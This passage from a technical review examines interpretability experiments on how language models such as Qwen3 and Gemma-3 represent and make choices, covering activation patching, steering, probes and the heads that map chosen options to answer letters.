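Bianco and Shiller ran their main causal tests at the last token after layer 15. They measured the margin between the answers, defined as the score for "2" minus the score for "3", which averaged 1.25 without intervention. Replacing the whole state with the average state for pain prompts or for pleasure prompts changed the margin by 0.00. Removing only the component along the direction from the pain average to the pleasure average lowered the margin by 0.125.

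Even that small fall may not be real. Every margin in the paper is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests low-precision arithmetic. In one common 16-bit format, scores between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step could produce the whole fall. In each test, the lowest and highest margins equalled the mean, as they would if the test used only one prompt.

The model's choices plainly depend on pain and pleasure, so the results don't show that it ignores them. A better explanation is that the test came too early in the network. Bianco and Shiller searched 16 of the model's 42 layers and described layers 14 and 15 as late, but 26 layers follow. Those layers can use information from the word "pain" at its own position, whatever the last token contained at layer 15. Patching the tokens of the pain clause, or the last token at layer 25, would have been more informative.

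The choice of donor also weakens the test. With numerical intensities, the model answers "2" to both the pain and pleasure prompts, so exchanging their average states might not change the answer even at the right layer. The prompt that mentions no feeling would contrast better with the pain prompt, because the model answers "3" to it.

Steering had clearer effects, but only at high strength. Adding 200 units of the pleasure-minus-pain direction raised the margin by 0.94, and subtracting 200 lowered it by 1.56. The margin did not move between −2 and +2 units. For comparison, 200 units of the direction that feeds straight into the scores for "2" and "3" changed the margin by about 50 to 59. The effect of the pleasure-minus-pain direction reversed at layer 13, where adding it favoured "3". Its largest effects, +2.00 and −2.19, were at the attention output of layer 14. Bianco and Shiller acknowledge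 that such large additions may produce states unlike any the model reaches by itself.

The steering direction also mixes the feeling with the digit, because pain always goes with 3 and pleasure always goes with 2. Adding it could favour "2" because it encodes that digit, even if pleasure plays no role. Comparing prompts that attach pain to 3 with prompts that attach it to 1 would separate the digit from the feeling, since the prompts would differ only in that digit. A model that avoids pain would answer "2" when the pain is on 3 and "3" when it is on 1, so a general signal for pain couldn't explain the effect of a patch between them.

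### Delays and deadlines

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 36 layers. Its most complete map by token position comes from a task in which the model classifies a goal and has no options to value. Its experiments on choices between investments cover fewer positions.

#### Classifying a goal

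In one pair of prompts, the first describes the goal of cooking a warm dinner for the family, and the second describes becoming a top chef in the city. Both then ask "Is this a short-term or long-term goal?", and the model completes the answer with "short" or "long". Half the pairs name the two terms in the opposite order. Every prompt has 34 tokens, so positions line up. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched the 160 of 200 pairs that the model classified correctly.

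The effect moved through the prompt in three overlapping stages:

- In layers 0 to 19, patching worked at the tokens that state the goal.
- In layers 12 to 26, it worked at the words "short-term or long-term".
- From layer 20, it worked at the last token.

In this task, the model only has to match a goal to one of two descriptions, not compare values. Yet the three stages form the staircase expected from a model that compares two options while reading the second, because the words "short-term or long-term" are the same in both prompts of a pair. A staircase in a choice prompt could therefore also come from matching.

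At the last token, patching had no measurable effect on the logit difference through layer 19. Between layers 20 and 27, the effect rose from under 10% of the gap between the unpatched runs to 84% when the donor's answer was "short" and 80% when it was "long". Attention outputs had the largest effects, peaking at 0.31 in layer 24. The one-position networks peaked later, at 0.13 in layer 27. A comparison at the end of the prompt should produce the same order, so the order, like the staircase, is not specific to valuing.

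#### The asymmetry between "short" and "long"

Patching raised the donor's answer at nearly the same rate in both directions, but it lowered the recipient's original answer more slowly when that answer was "short". The table gives the first layer at which the patch reached each share of the full reduction in the original answer's log-probability.

| Share of the reduction | Lowering "long" | Lowering "short" |
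|---|---|---|
| 50% | layer 25 | layer 27 |
| 75% | layer 27 | layer 31 |
| 90% | layer 32 | layer 35 |

The model therefore needs two to four more layers to suppress "short" than to suppress "long". Its errors also favour "short". Rios-Sialer and colleagues judged 25 of the 40 misclassified pairs to be ambiguous, and the model wrongly answered "short" in the other 15. They don't claim that the slower suppression of "short" causes those errors. No single layer accounts for the slower suppression. They had expected to find its source in the one-position networks, but patching those networks had only small effects, in mixed directions.

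The logit difference almost completely hides this asymmetry, because the layers at which it reaches each of those shares differ by at most one between the two directions. An experiment on choices could miss a similar default towards "A" or the first slot unless it records both answers' scores.

The patches may also carry information about something other than time. Nearly half of the pairs contrast an everyday activity with mastery or a career, and the long-term goals often contain words that suggest prestige, such as "top" and "professional". Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest a control that patches between two goals with the same time horizon, but they have not run it.

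#### Choosing an investment

The choice prompts offer, for example, $20,000 in 6 months or $500,000 in 10 years. Some add a time horizon, such as 8 months, and ask which option gives the greatest benefit within it. Rios-Sialer and colleagues patched 71 pairs of prompts that differed in how they framed time. At the last token before the chosen label, copying the residual stream began to have an effect at about layer 19 or 20 and transferred nearly the whole difference by layer 24. The attention output at layer 24 was again the most influential single component, and replacing it with the output from the altered prompt removed 56% of the difference.

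Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared token positions for only one pair of prompts. One prompt included a 24-token sentence setting an 8-month horizon, and the model chose $20,000 in 6 months. The other omitted that sentence, and the model chose $500,000 in 10 years. Copying states from the prompt without the horizon into the prompt with it was most disruptive at the horizon sentence. Copying in the other direction worked best about 30 tokens later, where the model begins its reply. The researchers conclude that the model stores the horizon at one position and reads it at another.

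That conclusion is plausible, but this pair of prompts is an imperfect test of it because the shorter one has no tokens that correspond to the horizon sentence. The alignment method filled the gap with states from the instruction that follows, so the disruption may come partly from replacing the sentence with unrelated material. The mismatch could also explain why the reverse copy worked only later, since the shorter prompt has no token positions for the missing sentence.

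The horizon comes after both investments in the prompt, so the states at the option tokens are the same whether the horizon is 8 months or absent. The model therefore can't have stored deadline-adjusted values there. It must either store default values at those tokens and adjust them later, or store only the amounts and delays and value the options afterwards. Putting the horizon before the options would allow the same test as the prompts about pottery and poetry.

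Some effects also depended on whether the prompts contained a deadline, which makes it harder to treat these maps as maps of preference. Both prompts contained one in 57 of the pairs, and neither did in 10. The one-position networks had strong effects in the first group and weak effects in the second, while attention at layers 21 and 22 mattered in both. Some of the components found by changing a deadline may therefore process the deadline sentence and play little part in choices without one, although 10 pairs are few.

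The model also uses deadlines poorly. With deadlines of 1 to 5 years, only the 6-month investment can pay out in time, but the model chose the 10-year investment 47% to 53% of the time, largely according to which option came first. A patch between prompts with different deadlines could therefore transfer a preference for an option's position in the prompt.

The same caution applies to Rios-Sialer and colleagues' analysis of the states after the user's message, which reduced those states to their main directions of variation. At the end-of-turn token, the states were ordered by time horizon, but prompts leading to short and long choices overlapped. Three tokens later, at the word "assistant", the two groups were clearly separated. The researchers interpret this position as the point where the model turns a horizon into a choice. But at the next token, the groups were already separable after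 the first layer, where the model can hardly have weighed the investments. That early separation more likely reflects something in the prompt that predicts the choice, such as the horizon or the order of the options.

### Why changing one option isn't enough

The table shows where each intervention changed the answer. It leaves out results from probes.

| What changed | Tokens that state it | Tokens in between | End of the prompt or start of the reply |
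|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the fee | effect in two of three models | not in the final test | effect in the same two models |
| Fee described as a wait | none at the number; the words about waiting not tested | not in the final test | effect in all three models |
| Pain or pleasure | not tested | not tested | none from replacing the state at layer 15 |
| Goal to classify | strong in layers 0–19 | effect in layers 12–26 | strong from layer 20 |
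| Investment horizon (one pair) | disruption, with imperfect alignment | little effect | strong by about layer 24 |

In studies that tested both the words stating a cost, reward or delay and the tokens near the answer, changing that information affected the choice in earlier layers at the stating words and in later layers near the answer. Most of this pattern follows from the architecture, so the layer at which the information starts to matter near the answer is more informative. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, information about a goal and information about a deadline both began to have an effect there at around layer 20, a little over halfway through the network. This similarity could equally reflect a shared stage for producing answers or a shared representation of time.

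None of these experiments can distinguish a state that holds the value of one option from a state that holds the result of comparing two, because the comparison changed whenever the value did. Suppose that asking the expert is worth 0.8 to the model and answering alone is worth 0.6. A fee of 0.1 lowers the value of asking to 0.7 and its lead over answering alone from 0.2 to 0.1. A patch that carries the value reduces the margin by the same amount as one that carries the lead.

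Separating them requires a donor in which the other option has changed too. You and colleagues always copied states between prompts with the same question, so the model's chance of answering correctly by itself stayed fixed. A donor with an easier question would change that, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Value of asking | Value of answering alone | Lead of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, with a hard question | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
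| Donor, with an easy question | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

If the copied state holds only the value of asking, the model now compares 0.7 with 0.3 in the recipient run and should become more inclined to ask. If the state holds asking's lead over answering alone, the recipient run receives −0.2 and the model should answer alone. The experiment would need to keep the digit for asking the same in both prompts. It would also need to use values fitted to the model's choices, because these models respond poorly to expected scores.

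This test would suit the cost number or the last token of the terms, because You and colleagues describe a prompt that gives the question before the cost. It would be less conclusive at the response position, because a state there could hold both values without having compared them. That state would also carry over the donor's 0.7 and 0.9, so the model would answer alone whether or not it had already compared them.

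## The choice held at the end of the prompt

In Gemma-3-27B's chat format, an end-of-turn token follows the options, and a few more tokens then open the model's reply. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the end-of-turn token holds the model's choice by the time the reply begins. They ran the test only on this model and call their evidence tentative.

### Patching the end-of-turn token

The experiment used all 4,950 pairs of 100 tasks that covered the range of fitted values. The model saw each pair in both orders, five times per order. For each recipient prompt, the donor was the same pair in reverse order. Gilg and colleagues copied the donor's states at the end-of-turn token and the newline after it into the recipient, then checked whether the model now chose the other task. A pilot showed that the newline had no effect on its own, and the effect disappeared when they left the end-of-turn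 token out of the patch.

Patching every layer at once flipped the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 orderings. Patching one layer at a time, on 932 orderings per layer, gave a sharply bounded window:

- Up to layer 24, almost no choices flipped.
- Over layers 25 to 27, the flip rate rose.
- Over layers 28 to 34, more than half of the choices flipped.
- From layer 35, the flip rate was close to zero again.

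The failure of early patches suggests that the decisive information arrives after layer 24. The token could still hold some information about the tasks before layer 25, because a single-layer patch can fail when later layers overwrite it with the recipient's own information. By layer 28, patching one layer works about as well as patching all of them, so the state there seems to hold nearly everything this position contributes to the choice.

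A patch at layer 34 still flips most choices, but a patch at layer 35 flips almost none, so other positions must read important information from that state at about layer 35. Gilg and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that the reading could happen anywhere in layers 28 to 34. If all of it had happened at layer 30, though, patches at layers 31 to 34 would have come too late to flip the choice. Some reading may still happen earlier, since a flip rate can hide partial effects.

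Option value remains readable at the end-of-turn token well past layer 35, where changing that token's state no longer affects the choice. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found no such cutoff in their goal-classification task because they patched the answer position.

#### The sequence with the option tokens

Steering the option tokens in the same model worked best at layers 17 to 26, just before the end-of-turn patches take effect. Together, the two windows suggest a relay:

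1. The option tokens carry information that favours one task, and later positions read most of it by about layer 26.
2. The end-of-turn token takes in this information, or a choice based on it, over layers 25 to 27.
3. At about layer 35, the positions that begin the reply read the choice from the end-of-turn token.
4. The remaining layers, about 40% of the network, turn it into words.

The results of the two experiments do not match exactly. The effect of steering the option tokens collapsed only above layer 35, so those tokens still had some influence when the end-of-turn token already held the choice. Later positions may also use the options directly, for example to match the chosen task with its label. The experiments also made different changes, since one added a single direction and the other replaced a whole state.

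To test whether the end-of-turn token relays the steered signal to the reply, a researcher could steer the option tokens at layer 23 while holding the end-of-turn token at its unsteered states. If the signal passes through that token, steering should mostly stop working. If steering still works, the signal has another route to the reply.

Not every boundary token has this role. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) examined how Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters prepare the rhyme for the second line of a couplet. Copying the state at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in the larger models, with a peak effect of 0.48 at 4 billion parameters and 0.74 at 32 billion. Copying the state at the newline between the lines had no clear effect at any size. A collecting point may be more useful for choices because a choice depends on two whole task descriptions, while the rhyme depends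 on one word that later tokens can attend to directly. The two experiments also used different models, which could explain the difference.

### Why the baseline rises from 57% to 84%

Gilg and colleagues then used 200 orderings to ask what the copied state contains. They patched all layers and varied what the donor and recipient had in common:

| Difference between donor and recipient | Flip rate |
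|---|---|
| Order of the tasks only | 84% |
| Order, and labels renamed from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" | 75% |
| One task replaced | between 84% and 31% |
| Both tasks replaced with unrelated ones | 31% |

The 84% condition uses the same kind of patch that flipped only 56.9% of choices in the main experiment. Gilg and colleagues don't explain the difference, or how they selected the 200 orderings. Chance doesn't plausibly explain it, because the 95% interval around 84% for 200 orderings is about 78% to 88%.

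The most likely explanation is that the 200 orderings contain more pairs with a clear preference. The main experiment used every possible pair of 100 tasks, including near-ties where order may decide the choice. When the model picks the same slot in both orders, copying a slot or label signal does not change the choice. If such pairs never flip and all others flip 84% of the time, the others would need to make up 68% of the main experiment's orderings to produce its result.

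Other kinds of selection, such as keeping orderings that had already flipped in the main experiment, would also raise the rate. Whatever the reason, 84% probably describes favourable cases, so the lower figure is the better estimate for an arbitrary pair from the 100 tasks. Reporting flip rates separately for pairs where the model has a stable preference and pairs where its choice follows the order would show how much of the difference comes from position bias.

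### Slot, task or both

Gilg and colleagues interpret the transfer tests as evidence of two components. A slot component ("pick the second one") accounts for the 31% of choices that flip even among unrelated tasks. A task-identity component ("pick the poem") accounts for the other 53 percentage points and works only if the preferred task is present. When it is present, they argue, both components point to the same option and the choice flips reliably.

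In a swapped pair, however, the signals can't agree. Each task is in one slot in the donor and the other slot in the recipient, so the donor's winning slot and the donor's winning task always point to different options in the recipient. This table uses a recipient that lists the poem first and the bug fix second:

| Model's behaviour | Recipient's choice | Donor's choice | After copying a slot signal | After copying a task signal |
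|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the poem in both orders | poem (first) | poem (second) | bug fix: flip | poem: no flip |
| Picks the first slot in both orders | poem (first) | bug fix (first) | poem: no flip | bug fix: flip |

If the preferred task is the same in both orders, a pure task signal shouldn't cause a flip. It should work against the slot signal and lower the flip rate. A task signal could raise the rate only in pairs where the model's choice depends on the order. The 200 orderings might include many such pairs, but then the two components would flip different pairs instead of reinforcing each other.

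The renaming result supports the idea that the state encodes an option's slot. A state that encoded only the letter "B" would have no obvious effect in a prompt that offers "Task 1" and "Task 2", yet 75% of choices flipped. The label may still contribute a little, since the flip rate fell from 84% to 75%, but that drop is small for samples of about 200.

#### Other explanations for the 53-point gap

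A slot signal alone could produce much of the gap, because the two conditions may not give it equal chances to flip the choice. When the model prefers the same task in both orders, the donor and recipient always choose opposite slots. When both tasks are unrelated, the recipient may already choose the donor's slot about half the time. Copying "the second one" into a run that would have chosen the second task changes nothing. A slot signal that works 84% of the time would then flip only 42% of choices, leaving 11 points of the gap to explain instead of 53.

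This calculation doesn't apply if Gilg and colleagues used only recipients that had chosen the opposite slot, and they don't report whether they did. Comparing how often the patched model and the unpatched recipient pick the donor's slot would settle the matter.

The slot signal may also have a weaker effect when the recipient prompt contains different tasks from the donor prompt. The donor's state probably describes the donor's tasks as well as the choice between them. If that description matches nothing in the recipient prompt, later positions may rely more on the option tokens. The flip rate would then depend on which tasks are present, even though the signal that causes the flip refers only to a slot.

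#### A patch that would decide it

The best test gives each signal a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, built such a test for looking up facts in a prompt. In the recipient prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the donor prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the donor's last-token state just before the model retrieves the answer. Three outcomes would each identify a different signal:

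- "Jam" means that the state codes the second position in the list.
- "Ale" means that it codes Ann, whose drink in the recipient is ale.
- "Pie" means that it points to the word "pie" itself.

All three signals appeared in nine models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. In gemma-2-2b-it, with 20 people in the list, the position signal controlled the answer near the beginning and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. A list of two options has no middle, so if choices work like lookups, this result suggests a strong slot signal in pairwise prompts and leaves room for task signals in longer lists.

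The same approach works for preferences with three options:

| Prompt | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | poem | spreadsheet | bug fix | "A" |
| Donor | spreadsheet | bug fix | translate a menu | "B" |

This assumes that the model values translating menus less than fixing bugs. If the end-of-turn state encodes the slot or label, the patched recipient should answer "B" and choose the spreadsheet, its least-valued task. If the state encodes the task, it should answer "C" and choose the bug fix. If neither signal transfers, the answer should stay "A". The same prompts give a separate percentage for each signal, which avoids inferring one by subtracting flip rates from different conditions. Replacing more of the shared tasks would show whether the slot signal weakens as the prompts have less in common.

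### A finished verdict or two stored values

Even a clear slot signal at the end-of-turn token wouldn't show that the model compares the tasks there. The model could have compared them at the second option's tokens and passed the result on. The signal could also come from two values that the model compares later, either in a later layer at the same token or at the start of the reply.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) blocked attention between tokens to test whether a model that states its confidence in an answer computes that confidence when asked or retrieves an earlier result. Stopping the position that produces the rating from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control block did. Stopping all later tokens from attending to the last token of the answer changed 50%. The experiments suggest that the information originates at the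 answer tokens, then passes through a token just after the answer to the position that produces the rating.

In a choice prompt, a researcher could block every position after the end-of-turn token from attending to the option tokens, starting at layer 28. If the model still makes the same choice, those positions no longer need to read the options to determine it. But they might still be comparing two values read from the end-of-turn token. Blocking a single route can also fail to stop the information from getting through. In the confidence experiments, when the prompt contained more text before the rating, blocking only the direct route from the token just after the answer had little effect, probably because intermediate tokens relayed the information.

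#### Changing one value at a time

To separate a verdict from two values, an experiment has to change the value for one slot and leave the other alone. That requires a direction at the end-of-turn token that tracks the first option's value. A researcher could find one by training a probe on many prompts in which the two options' values vary independently. The next step is to exchange only the coordinate along this direction, using a donor such as this one:

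| Prompt | First option's value | Second option's value | First option's lead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1.36 | 0.84 | +0.52 | "A" |
| Donor | 1.10 | 1.50 | −0.40 | "B" |

If the state stores two values, the patched recipient compares 1.10 with 0.84. The first option still leads by 0.26, so the answer stays "A". If the state stores only the lead, or a verdict based on it, the probe must be estimating the first option's value from that. Exchanging the coordinate then exchanges the lead, and the answer should become "B".

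The probes give a preliminary check of whether both values are present or only the lead. If only the lead is present, the directions for the first and second values should be almost exact opposites, and neither probe should predict its value among prompts with the same lead. The probes should still work among those prompts if both values are present.

Repeating the exchange at each layer could locate the comparison. If the state behaves like two values at layer 27 and like a verdict at layer 33, the model compares the values at the end-of-turn token between those layers. If the state behaves like a verdict from the first layer at which a patch works, the comparison probably happened earlier, while the model was reading the second option. If it behaves like two values up to layer 34, the comparison happens at the first positions of the reply.

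Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated two steps of a lookup in a similar way. They used a donor prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the recipient prompt. Copying the donor's state one layer before retrieval finished did not make the model answer "cod", because the state contained a pointer to a word that wasn't in the recipient prompt. The same patch one layer later did produce "cod", because the state by then contained the answer itself.

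A common shortcut is to decode each layer's state as if it were the final one and see when the right answer scores highest. Eliasof found that such readouts usefully distinguish between answers only well after the middle layers. This doesn't show when the model compares its options, because decoding detects a result only once it is in a form that directly favours output tokens. For example, the model could store its choice as "the second one" many layers before that choice makes the letter "B" more likely.

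### Choices that take more than one token

Under the prompt printed in Gilg and colleagues' *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, the reply should start with "Task" whichever task the model picks, so the first token of the reply doesn't indicate the choice. The letter comes next, and the model predicts it at the position of the "Task" token. Whatever the end-of-turn token stores must therefore remain available after the model has begun to reply.

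Measuring only the first token would miss this choice entirely. One remedy is to score whole answers, as *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does for models that read numbers from charts. The score of an answer a with tokens a₁, a₂ and so on is

S(a) = Σ log P(aₜ | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

For the numbers 17 and 15, written one digit at a time, the first term is the same in both sums. The difference between the scores is therefore

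S(17) − S(15) = log P(7 | "1") − log P(5 | "1")

This equals the logit difference between "7" and "5" after the model has written "1". The calculation is this simple only because the two answers have the same length. A longer answer adds more negative terms to its score, which can lower the score for reasons unrelated to preference.

#### From 17 to 15 after the same first digit

Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, traced a choice across such a shared token. They asked Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, for an integer from 1 to 30. Any integer in that range is a valid answer, so a preference here means that the model gives some of them more probability than others. The prompt doesn't list options to compare, so the task is better suited to studying how a choice persists than how a model values alternatives.

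One neuron in the one-position network of layer 29 can strongly influence which number the model chooses. When the range was 1 to 40, setting this neuron to zero raised the share of sampled answers equal to 17 from 2% to 77% across 16 new wordings of the request. Among 100 random neurons, the largest increase in the probability of 17 was 0.3 percentage points.

For the main experiment, they used the prompt "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]." At the last position before the number, they raised the neuron's activation from −9.86 to −8.04. They removed the edit before the model processed the first digit. The answer changed from 17 to 15, although both runs first wrote "1":

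| Measure | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 17 among the 30 integers | 59.6% | 49.2% |
| Probability of 15 among the 30 integers | 40.4% | 50.7% |
| Logit difference, "7" minus "5", after "1" | +0.390 | −0.030 |

#### How the edit reaches the second digit

While generating text, a model stores the attention keys and values of earlier positions in a *cache* so it doesn't have to recompute them. Both runs process the same digit "1" with the same weights, so any difference in the second digit must come from the cached keys and values for the position before the "1". The edit comes after layer 29's attention step, so it can change only the keys and values of layers 30 to 35 at that position.

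Exchanging all of these between the runs exchanged the answers, as the architecture guarantees. Huang and Liu then exchanged smaller parts. Layers 32 and 33 had the largest effect of the three two-layer windows they tested:

| Cached states inserted, layers 32–33 | Logit difference before | Logit difference after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited states into the unedited run | +0.390 | +0.104 | stays 17 |
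| Unedited states into the edited run | −0.030 | +0.257 | 15 becomes 17 |

Each exchange covered about 68% of the distance between the two runs, but only one changed the answer. The edited run was almost tied, so a small shift was enough to restore 17. Counting only changed answers would have missed the effect in the other direction. Exchanging attention values alone covered about 54% of the distance, and exchanging keys alone covered about 14%. The edit therefore worked mainly by changing the content that later positions receive, and less by changing how much they attend to it.

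#### How later layers reshape the influence

Huang and Liu next looked at the attention heads in layer 33 that read this cache while the model processes the "1". In the edited run, they replaced either the output of head 26 or the outputs of the other 31 heads with those from a run in which layers 32 and 33 had the unedited attention values. Either replacement restored the answer 17.

| Effect on the logit difference | Head 26 | Other 31 heads |
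|---|---|---|
| Immediate contribution | +0.022 | +0.023 |
| Final effect | +0.153 | +0.034 |
| Final effect with the one-position networks of layers 34 and 35 held fixed | +0.033 | +0.031 |

The immediate contributions were nearly equal, but the final effect of head 26 was 4.5 times as large. To find the cause, Huang and Liu fixed the outputs of the one-position networks in layers 34 and 35 at their values from the edited run without any head replacement. The difference between the two final effects fell from 0.119 to about 0.002, so these networks account for nearly all of the difference. As with self-repair, a component's direct contribution to the output can poorly predict its final effect.

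The late networks don't have a fixed role, either. For the other 31 heads, holding only layer 34's network fixed raised the effect from 0.034 to 0.062, while holding only layer 35's fixed lowered it to 0.010. Huang and Liu calculated these two figures from saved states, without generating new answers.

#### What the authors do not claim

Huang and Liu present the switch from 17 to 15 as an example showing that such a switch is possible. Of the 199 edits and control conditions they measured across 18 wordings, only this one changed the most probable answer. In the wording they selected, 17 and 15 were nearly tied before the edit, with a log-probability gap of 0.39, compared with a median of 19.8 across the 18 wordings.

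On another wording, a slightly stronger edit lowered the logit difference between "7" and "5" from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer stayed 17. Of 12 new wordings tried next, one met the conditions for a further test. On that wording, holding the late networks fixed again reduced the difference between head 26 and the other heads, from 0.147 to 0.010, but the answer never changed. So the influence carried over to new prompts more readily than the change of answer did.

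They also list limits on the evidence for this route. The detailed tracing covers one model and English requests over small ranges. Their control head changed the state much less than head 26 did, so the comparison can't show that head 26's effect is due to anything more than the size of its change. The percentages for the cache, the heads and the neuron use different baselines, so they can't be multiplied to give the strength of a single path. Some patched runs combine states that may never occur together naturally.

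Editing the neuron can push the model from one number to another, but the neuron accounts for little of the change in the model's answers when the request is reworded. Huang and Liu replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt that phrased the request differently, for example by asking for a random number. They scored how far the answer probabilities moved towards those of the other prompt, with 1 for a complete match and negative scores for movement away from it. On one set of such pairs, replacing the neuron's value scored −0.06, while replacing the whole residual stream at layer 29 scored 0.42. Huang and Liu do not establish where the model's preference for 17 comes from or which other components produce it.

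## From the chosen option to the answer label

After a model chooses the poem, it still has to output the poem's label, "A". This step depends on which letter labels the poem, not on how good the poem is. A patch that changes which letter the model retrieves can therefore flip the answer, just as a patch to the value comparison would.

Nearly all the evidence on this step comes from multiple-choice questions with a correct answer, not from preferences. The step should also apply to preferences, because any prompt with labelled options requires the model to connect the chosen option with its label, however it chose. The evidence on how a model chooses is less transferable, because whether it chooses the poem depends on the alternative, whereas "white" is the right colour for a white object whatever else is on the list.

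### Heads that copy the letter

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied the label step in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. Knowing an answer and naming its letter were partly separate abilities. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when judged by the letter, which is about chance, and 32% by the text of the answer. The full model scored 68% by the letter and 65% by the text.

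In the full model, 32 attention heads and 13 one-position networks accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the right letter's score. The most informative group was the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and raise that letter's score. They appear to depend on what Lieberum and colleagues call "content gatherers", earlier heads that attend from the last token to the text of the right answer. The main content gatherer is in layer 24, and the correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40.

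To find out how the correct letter heads pick a letter, the researchers took the vectors that determine where these heads attend and reduced them to three dimensions, which did not hurt performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that these dimensions encode "Nth item in a list" and tested this by replacing A, B, C and D with random capital letters. The reduced heads then recovered only a third to a half of the loss, and with digits as labels the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads therefore seem to respond partly to an option's place in the list and partly to the particular letter that labels it.

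In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) copied the last token's state from a donor prompt into a recipient prompt in three smaller open models. Their clearest results come from Olmo 0724 7B Instruct (32 layers). When the donor had the right answer in a different slot, copying the state at layer 24 or later changed the model's answer, and a single attention head in layer 24 accounted for the effect. When the right answer stayed in the same slot but the donor used the labels A to D and the recipient used 1 to 4, the key layer was 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the answer's slot and layer 29 its label.

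The results were similar when the options had the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X. Decoding the intermediate states showed that both models first favoured A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. Olmo switched to the prompt's labels at layer 29, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B did so at layer 23 of 28.

The ability to name the letter also appears at a distinct point in training. Between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, the base version of Olmo went from near chance to nearly 100% accuracy on simple colour questions. Some checkpoints that did well on these questions still did poorly on harder ones.

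### Looking up a label by its place in the list

The model can get from a place to a label only if it has stored the two together. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that a model gives the items in each linked pair a shared abstract mark, which they call a binding ID. To answer a question about one item, the model retrieves the item with the same mark. In the poem prompt, "A" and the poem task would share one mark, and "B" and the bug fix would share another.

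Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, found that a few directions in activation space encode the order in which items appear. When they changed an activation along the main direction, the model retrieved a different item's partner. For example, a model that had read what each of several boxes contains would name the contents of the wrong box.

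Mueller and colleagues applied this idea to multiple-choice questions. They proposed that the model computes a pointer to the right answer's place, then uses it to fetch the label. To test this, they searched for a 16-dimensional part of the state that carries only the pointer, and counted how often exchanging that part produced the predicted label. At the best layer, the exchange worked for 93% of colour questions in Gemma-2 2B, 91% in Llama-3.1 8B and 100% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Copying the whole state at its best layer gave 77%, 68% and 99%. The search was trained to produce the predicted answers, so the scores show that such a part of the state exists and can control the label, but they are weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses it.

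In Gemma, the pointer could be isolated in the middle layers at the label of the right option, and in later layers at the last token. A label comes before its option's text, so the state at the label can't record that the option is right, except by elimination. But it can record the option's place in the list, and the option's text may pick up that place from the label and pass it on. That would make the result compatible with the content gatherers in Chinchilla, which read the text and not the label.

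More recent work supports the idea of a pointer but raises questions about how to identify one. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same route as a common finding, with order information forming at the items in intermediate layers and then moving to the last token. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which built on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, reports that nonlinear methods located such variables substantially better. But more flexible methods can also find patterns that the model doesn't use, so a higher score isn't necessarily stronger evidence.

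Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that after reading "Tim loves tea", a model can't find Tim by searching for a name that carries information about tea, because that information can't reach an earlier word. The same is true of a label such as "A" that comes before "Write a poem about rain", so the model must find the label through its place or through a direct pointer formed after reading the task. In their lookup tasks, a formula that combined place, direct pointers and searches by associated information predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement.

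### When the winner and its letter become readable

These studies mostly intervened at the last token, so they could have missed a decision made at an earlier one. Wong and colleagues looked at earlier positions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They used 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 colour questions. One colour question states that an object is white and asks for its colour. The options are white (A), grey (B), black (C) and brown (D), each on its own line, and the prompt ends with "Answer: (" so that the letter comes next.

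The colour questions don't name the object, so the model can't answer from memory. But the right answer is also the only option already mentioned, so a signal for "correct" could be a signal for "mentioned before".

Wong and colleagues therefore trained their probes on the science questions. One probe read the state at the newline after each option and predicted whether that option was correct. It did poorly in the early layers, improved through the middle ones and stayed accurate through the last layer. In layers 12 to 27 of Llama and 20 to 35 of Qwen, it also ranked the right colour first in every colour question without retraining. So the models had some general signal of correctness at the option boundaries.

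Another probe used the tokens after the list to predict which of the four options won. The winner was readable in the middle layers at the newline after the last option (the early signal mentioned before), but only in late layers at the answer prefix.

In ordinary prompts the first option is always A, so a probe for "the first option wins" can't be told apart from a probe for "the answer is A". Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while leaving the texts in order:

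> (C) white
> (A) grey
> (D) black
> (B) brown

The winner is now first in the list, but its letter is C. A probe trained on ordinary prompts will predict A if it reads the winner's place and C if it reads the letter. After the last option, the predictions matched the winner's place in the middle layers and didn't match its letter at any layer. Near the answer, they matched the letter in late layers and stopped matching the place.

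The models don't fully separate an option's position in the list from its letter. Shuffling the letters substantially rearranged Qwen's states at the label tokens, which suggests that its representation of position is mixed with alphabetical order. Llama's states depended more on the order of the list.

### Copying the correctness signal

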